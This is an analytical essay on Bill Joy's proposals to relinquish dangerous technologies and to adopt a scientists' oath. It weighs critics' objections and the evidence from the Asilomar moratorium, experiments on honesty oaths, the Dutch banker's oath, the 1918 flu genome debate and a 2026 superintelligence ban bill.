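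The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that engineers can object to wrongdoing without reporting it outside their company. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recount that Volkswagen's software engineers complained to management about code that detected emissions tests, but did not go to the authorities. By one estimate, the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. Fear for their jobs is a plausible reason the engineers did not report the code, though there may have been others.

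Some AI staff now have legal protection that Albery's scientists lacked. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers. The law supports the whistleblowing that Joy proposed. It does much less for employees who refuse to do the work, the part of his proposal that came from Bethe, because someone who only refuses has not reported anything.

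### Individual conscience and institutions

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his account. Their first reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), does not mention the oath. It compares Joy with the forecasters of the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power, and Brown and Duguid saw similar forces at work on genetically modified crops.

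In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) do touch on the oath, writing that individual scientists' refusal to work on dangerous technologies seemed weak compared with the threat. They wanted new institutions instead, and cited the many that Americans created in the early twentieth century in response to industrialization and migration to the cities. They also noted that modern laboratories watch one another closely, which makes a secret or careless release less likely and spreads the knowledge needed to respond.

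This criticism is fair when a scientist acts alone, but it is weaker against an oath that a whole profession takes and supports, because such an oath is itself an institution of the kind they recommended. They approved of the NIH's safety guidelines for genetic research and the Foresight Institute's for nanotechnology, which are fairly similar to a professional code. Their best example also depends on customers. Farmers and shoppers rejected StarLink, a genetically engineered corn, which cost its maker hundreds of millions of dollars, while licensing the corn had earned less than $1 million. A secret weapons laboratory has no customers, so the conscience of the people who work there matters more.

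### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Two of Joy's correspondents cited biologists as scientists who had restrained their own research. In his letter to Wired, the physicist Freeman Dyson praised their self-imposed moratorium on DNA research and thought they had behaved far more responsibly than physicists had 30 years earlier. The computer scientist Larry Smarr recommended a conference like the one at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for containing their experiments.

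The moratorium began in July 1974, though Dyson dated it to 1975 and 1976. Biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly ones that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that used DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones. By most accounts, laboratories observed the pause. Participants at the Asilomar meeting in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the risk, and in 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound the scientists it funded.

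They did so without an oath, and under conditions that a graduation pledge lacks. Berg's letter named particular experiments, so researchers could tell whether it applied to them. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders tended to know one another. The pause was also short, and it led to a meeting where those who had complied could help write the rules. In the invented example above, ten teams that ignored a seven-month pause would have about a 6 percent chance of causing a disaster before it ended, compared with 95 percent over 30 years.

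Smarr thought that a serious accident had been very unlikely and that containment had cost a great deal, but that the biologists' restraint had won public confidence and allowed the field to flourish. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a moratorium, but a poor one for giving up a technology permanently, because the biologists resumed their research after losing a few months of work.

### Experiments on codes and oaths

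Experiments test more directly whether a promise changes behaviour, though none involves dangerous research. McNamara and colleagues tested the ethical code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. They asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, then asked what they would do in 11 situations. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

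The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to continue work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would do this, as did six of the 56 who did not see it. The study measured only what people said they would do, and its sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The control group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the results suggest only that this code added little to a general reminder. Knowing about a relevant news story may have had more effect. None of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen case said they would build software to cheat a test, whereas some of the others were willing. Those 19 may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

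Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income, and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by underreporting. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income people declared. The table gives the results for five of the 22 conditions.

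| What participants promised | Average share of income declared | Participants who declared nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 9.4% |
| To provide honest information | 85.0% | 8.4% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 7.2% |
| The same, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 9.5% |
| To report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 4.8% |

The most effective oath named the exact act that people were about to perform. Swearing on one's honour was no more effective on average than a plain promise, and an appeal to public trust had almost no effect. These results are discouraging for most scientists' oaths, which appeal to humanity but name few particular acts. The American disarmament groups' pledge against weapons work is much closer to the most effective wording.

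Timing may matter too. People who made the plain promise just before reporting their income declared 87.3 percent of it, compared with 82.9 percent for those who made it before the sorting task. Across all the oaths, the researchers considered the gap too small to be meaningful. Still, a graduate might face the relevant temptation 20 years after the ceremony.

Other studies suggest that oaths have a small effect on average. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 124 earlier results that found a modest benefit, which shrank by up to half after correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a set of experiments in several countries, found a smaller effect than earlier reviews had, and in one of them the oath increased cheating.

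The closest test of a real professional oath comes from Dutch banking. Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in finance to swear or promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests first, and bankers who break this oath can face disciplinary action. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent actors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each said they wanted an €8,000 car and had €12,000 in savings, so the honest advice was usually to spend the savings, although the bank would earn more from a loan.

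When the customer did not mention the oath, 46.3 percent of the advisers favoured the loan, which was the more profitable product. When the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for, 29.9 percent did. Asking how the bank protected its clients' interests had no such effect, so mentioning the oath seems to have mattered. But all the advisers were legally required to have taken the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder and cannot show the effect of swearing it.

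A biologist may not know whether an experiment will be dangerous, whereas taxpayers and bankers know which choice is honest. A partial improvement is also worth less when one failure can be catastrophic. The most effective oath in the tax game roughly halved the number of people who declared nothing. If an oath halved the number of teams in the invented example, from 100 to 50, the chance of a disaster would still be 39 percent a year.

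### Recent promises of restraint

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They feared that immune systems would not recognize such bacteria and that natural predators would not control them. They wrote that nobody should create the organisms, and funders should not pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the signatories had themselves been working towards mirror life. Scientists and policymakers discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Like Berg's letter, the warning names a specific thing not to make and asks funders to help. It has not yet been seriously tested, because the signatories thought the first mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

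In 2018 thousands of AI researchers signed a pledge, organized by the Future of Life Institute, to take no part in developing or using weapons that choose and kill people without human control. The signatories included DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google separately promised that year not to build AI for any weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and the announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Dropping it did not break the pledge that he and DeepMind had signed, which covers only autonomous weapons, but Google had given up its broader commitment for much the reason McGinnis had predicted.

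## Would an oath or relinquishment do harm?

Many of Joy's critics thought restraint would make the world more dangerous or less free. Most were objecting to relinquishment, or to the police powers they expected it to need. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, made the most complete case in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000), which called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" but did not discuss the oath.

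### Disarming the responsible

Joy hoped that humanity could agree on what to give up, but More answered that six billion people would never renounce technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military strength. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero.

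Max More thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because careful people would stop and leave the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". So he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences against hostile nanotechnology, engineered pathogens and runaway artificial intelligence. He also wanted people to merge gradually with intelligent machines, so that the two would never become rivals.

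Like More, Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the board of the Foresight Institute, objected to relinquishment, and he had a related worry about timing. In a passage that appears in the institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he suggested that dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young, and that defences will probably contain them once it matures. Joy's limits might slow the constructive work and so lengthen the "window of vulnerability".

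Whether abstaining weakens the defence depends partly on who would cause the disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology would lead to four dangerous releases, and that research by responsible laboratories would stop half of them from becoming catastrophes, leaving two. If those laboratories would have caused three of the four releases by accident, abstaining leaves only one catastrophe, but if they would have caused just one, abstaining leaves three. Abstaining helps when the responsible laboratories would cause a larger share of the releases than their research would stop.

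More wrote as if nearly all the danger came from outsiders. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 are evidence against this. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove this. Responsible laboratories can also unintentionally help hostile groups by publishing results that the groups copy.

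The invented example also assumes that dangerous and defensive research are the same work, so nobody can give up one and keep the other. This is roughly true of nuclear weapons, because states protect themselves mainly by threatening to retaliate in kind. A country whose physicists all followed Bethe's appeal would lose its deterrent unless its rivals' physicists did the same. It is much less true of disease. Virginia Postrel, who attacked Joy in *Joy, to the World* (Reason, 2000), pointed out that the United States gave up biological weapons without closing its Centers for Disease Control or ceasing to vaccinate its troops. She was arguing that a society needs many ways to recover from disasters it cannot foresee, but her example also shows that a country can give up a weapon and keep the defence.

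More's argument is therefore strong against giving up whole fields, which would mean losing vaccines as well as weapons, but it has little force against the student pledge, whose signers may work on any defence. The danger he feared most would also have been hard to defend against with any method known in 2000. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, whereas Freeman Dyson told Wired that the real dangers came from biotechnology.

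### Lives lost to delay

More objected on ethical grounds that billions of people were suffering from conditions the new technologies might cure, and that others were already regaining sight or hearing through implants. He included ageing among these conditions and called ordinary death the "serial extinction" of humanity. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is a good bet because it requires giving up little and may bring an infinite reward. More accepted that relinquishment would be right if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm, but he thought it met neither condition.

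As a rough calculation, suppose that relinquishment delayed new medicine by one year, and that the medicine would have prevented every death that year. About 52 million people died in 2000, out of a world population of about 6.1 billion, so about 0.85 percent of the people alive would die because of the delay. Relinquishment would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.85 percentage points, for example from the 30 percent that Joy quoted from John Leslie to 29 percent. The assumption about medicine is extremely generous to More, so the lost benefits would decide against relinquishment only if he was also right that it would leave the risk as high as before.

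A longer delay would cause more deaths. On the same assumption, a twenty-year delay would result in the deaths of about 17 percent of the population. Joy proposed no time limit.

More also had an objection that did not depend on the level of risk. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who valued the unfettered search for knowledge, and he found "mere survival" inadequate as a goal. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, held a similar view and told Wired that if machines were one day to transcend humans, "so be it". These are honest statements of value, but they give people who would rather the species survived no reason to reject relinquishment.

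The dispute became personal at the San Francisco forum of February 2001, over Joy's remark about forgoing research that might save a child with cancer. He said "people have left the room" when he had suggested this before. According to Scheinin, he added that he might forgo new treatments himself if they required risky genetic research. Ken Culver of Novartis asked whether people really wanted to give up their understanding of the human genome because of a "speculative theory" about sinister behaviour. He also argued that bioterrorism had not happened, seven months before the anthrax letters. Manuela Veloso told Joy that he was determined to fix every bug in his software but did not want other scientists to fix people. When Culver objected that everyone's health was at stake, Joy replied that not knowing everything might also benefit the group.

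Philip Clayton, a philosopher on the panel, asked the others not to dismiss Joy's predictions. Joy had mentioned a story, which Scheinin thought apocryphal, about Native American elders who considered how every decision would affect the next seven generations. Clayton asked whether people ever voted for the good of the seventh generation, or only for their own. This is a fair challenge to Culver, because the patients a delay would harm are alive and can object, while most of the people a catastrophe would deprive of a life have not been born and cannot.

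None of this is an argument against most versions of the oath. The student pledge would not prevent a scientist from developing a cure for a child's cancer, because the scientist intends to help.

### Secret laboratories and police powers

John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, objected to a legal ban. He told Wired that outlawing nanotechnology would drive it underground, leaving everyone else unprepared when a secret laboratory made a breakthrough and used it in commerce or war. He expected a worldwide police state that hunted down researchers to work about as well as the war on drugs and to destroy the right to be left alone. He preferred to keep moving faster than the problems arose. Stock doubted that people would agree to give up advanced technology before a disaster, so he thought only an "intrusive totalitarian solution"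 imposed on the whole world could seriously delay it.

In a March 2001 article in *The American Spectator*, the technology writer George Gilder and his co-author Richard Vigilante treated Joy's essay as a perhaps unwitting rationale for state control. They too attacked relinquishment and the government power behind it. Gilder had an indirect part in the essay's history, since Joy recalled that he and Kurzweil had met at Gilder's Telecosm conference.

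Postrel was one of the few critics to mention Joy's code of conduct, but only as part of his enforcement plan, which she called "naive, blinkered, and totalitarian". She argued in Reason that inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and mountain hideaway on the planet, because Joy himself expected small groups to be able to use the technologies. She thought the temptation to cheat would be enormous, since China and India would want nanotechnology for its promise of plenty even if it had no military use, and there would always be rich people willing to pay for research that might cure someone they loved.

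Postrel's argument about garages is hard to answer if Joy was right about how accessible the technologies would become. But her main example of failed inspection, Iraq, now looks weak. She wrote that weapons of mass destruction were easy to hide and suggested that Joy spend some time in Baghdad. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, soon after United Nations inspections began. However, Iraq had just lost a war, and few countries would accept such inspections otherwise.

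Stock's claim that only totalitarian rule could cause a serious delay was too strong. Dozens of countries have used ordinary laws to ban cloning babies, and more than 25 years later there is no credible evidence that anyone has produced a cloned baby. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that a determined researcher can get around the rules, but also that a government can punish him without mass surveillance. Cloning babies is fairly easy to give up because few people want a cloned baby and armies have no use for one. Gilmore and Postrel's argument is much stronger for technologies that are profitable or give their owners a military advantage.

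A voluntary oath avoids these objections because it needs no enforcement. Rushworth Kidder, the founder of the Institute for Global Ethics, gave this reason for preferring ethics to regulation at the Camden conference in 2000. But Joy's original plan tied the oath to inspections, so critics of the essay were right to connect the two, although he later turned to self-policing. Peter Trei, a software engineer at RSA Security, wrote in a letter to Wired that the essay was "manna from heaven" for people who wanted tighter central control. He expected them to cite it as a reason to restrict privacy and anonymity. Joy's preference for voluntary measures would do little to stop them from using his warnings this way.

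### Fears about the oath itself

Irving Lerch, the director of international scientific affairs at the American Physical Society, was one of the few people to argue that an oath in particular could do harm. He spoke in San Francisco at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), five days after the Grace Cathedral forum. He said many eminent scientists disliked the idea because they remembered the American loyalty oaths of the 1950s, which were meant to rid universities of socialism. The University of California alone dismissed 31 academics in 1950 for refusing to sign one.

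Unlike those oaths, the student pledge is not a condition of employment. But an employer or a university can make a voluntary oath compulsory, as Charles Schwartz did in his own classes at the same university in 1970. Lerch worried most about who would interpret the words. Different cultures and religions disagree about what counts as socially constructive work, and one period's judgement may look wrong in the next. He feared handing power over research to an "authoritarian meritocracy" that would arbitrarily curtail scientific freedom.

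Lerch also cited a warning by John Wiens, of Colorado State University, that scientists who become advocates may start to let the outcome they want influence how they interpret their results. A researcher who has sworn to prevent some harm might be too ready to find evidence of it. This would be a real drawback, although scientists who hope for a patent or a grant are similarly tempted to overlook such evidence.

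Other opponents have feared that people could use an oath to shut down particular fields, such as stem-cell research. The student pledge, for example, forbids work intended to harm human beings, and a signer who believes that an embryo is a human being could argue that it forbids destroying embryos for their cells. As long as signers interpret the pledge for themselves, this argument binds only those who accept it. It becomes dangerous if a committee gains the power to enforce one reading. The US government restricted the field without an oath in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem-cell lines that already existed.

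The AAAS considered the proposal but dropped it after its standing committee on scientific freedom and responsibility found an oath neither practical nor useful, Farrar reported in Times Higher Education. Lester Crawford, the committee's new chairman, spoke of "tepid interest" among scientists. Vivian Weil, who ran a centre for professional ethics in Illinois, had told the meeting that agreeing on common wording would be difficult, since she had collected 101 codes that scientists and engineers had proposed or adopted. Rotblat admitted that the decision was a blow, but was encouraged by the support of young scientists.

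Weil's collection is evidence against both Rotblat's hope and Lerch's fear. With so many competing texts and no body to enforce a common one, an oath was unlikely to become an instrument of control.

### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

More (2000), in the press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, counted Ray Kurzweil among those rebutting Joy. Kurzweil agreed with much of the warning, and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible, but he disagreed with the remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that giving up broad fields would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and would leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also argued that nanotechnology could not be singled out and stopped, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering.

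Ray Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment of specific designs. His examples were a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, and a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. A machine that escaped could not reproduce, and the operators could stop all the others by shutting off the server.

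These rules are clear enough for an engineer to follow, and they don't restrict the rest of nanotechnology. Max More accepted this kind of voluntary restraint where a safer design was available, though he warned that reckless developers would refuse it. Promising to follow the rules also required very little sacrifice in 2000, because nobody could build the machines they covered. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where every cell and virus carries its own genetic instructions. His examples therefore offered no protection against engineered disease, the nearest danger Joy described.

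Kurzweil relied on regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance to deal with the remaining danger. Some of Gilmore's criticism applies to the surveillance. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who liked distinguishing degrees of relinquishment, told Wired that kinds which "require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad". He presumably meant that the enforcers would keep powers that everyone else had given up.

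Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could work. He estimated that the damage they did was much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks, and expected people to respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill. Covid-19 has since partly tested this. Scientists produced effective vaccines extraordinarily fast, in less than a year, but governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths by the time Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020. A more lethal virus could do irreparable damage in the same time.

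Kurzweil thought he and Joy differed only over how much to relinquish. That understates how far Joy's essay went, since it proposed limits on the pursuit of knowledge itself, but it fits the narrower list of bans and precautions Joy published in *Libération* that August.

### The 1918 flu genome

Kurzweil and Joy took the same side in 2005. That October, American scientists completed the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919 and put it in a public database, and others reported that they had rebuilt the live virus. In a *New York Times* article called *Recipe for Destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy argued that publishing the sequence was extremely foolish, because it was in effect the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the virus would be easier to make than an atomic bomb and could kill more people if released. They called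 for scientific organisations to agree on limits to such publications, and for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against new viruses.

Kurzweil and Joy had each moved towards the other's position. Kurzweil now supported withholding a piece of biological knowledge, and Joy supported the sort of shield he had dismissed in two sentences in 2000. In 2006 Joy's venture capital firm raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, and he told Huang that the world needed several antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers could make quickly. He still believed that scientists could withhold some information and greatly reduce the risk "without losing much of our ability to innovate".

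The scientists who published the sequence thought openness would help defenders, because other laboratories could look for the same dangerous features in new strains of flu and test drugs and vaccines against them. A federal biosecurity advisory board had reviewed the reconstruction paper and supported its publication. No known attack has used the 1918 virus in the two decades since, but that is weak evidence that Joy and Kurzweil were wrong, because they were worried about a rare event.

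Withholding a sequence need not disarm anyone if vaccine researchers can still obtain it after a background check. Reynolds's worry about delay would then apply mainly to scientists whom the checks wrongly excluded or discouraged. Withholding also threatens free speech much less than the legal limits Joy had suggested in San Francisco. The 2005 article asked first for agreement among scientists, and an author or journal that chooses not to print a sequence is using its own judgement, not being censored by a government that punishes publication. Critics had called Joy an enemy of the open society for suggesting legal limits, and Scheinin quoted his answer: "What are we getting from society if we can't protect it from these kooks?" None of the panellists took up the question.

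### A ban on superintelligence

The objection to state enforcement has come up again in the debate over the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban AI systems far more capable than humans and those with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason, the magazine that published Postrel's reply to Joy, attacked the bill in November under the headline *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

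The objection in the headline is that a ban meant for a future danger may also cover technology already in use. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy on the same point, the granularity of relinquishment. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is closer to fine-grained relinquishment. Either version would be a law, so developers would have to obey it even if they thought the danger was imaginary, whereas they could decline to sign an oath.
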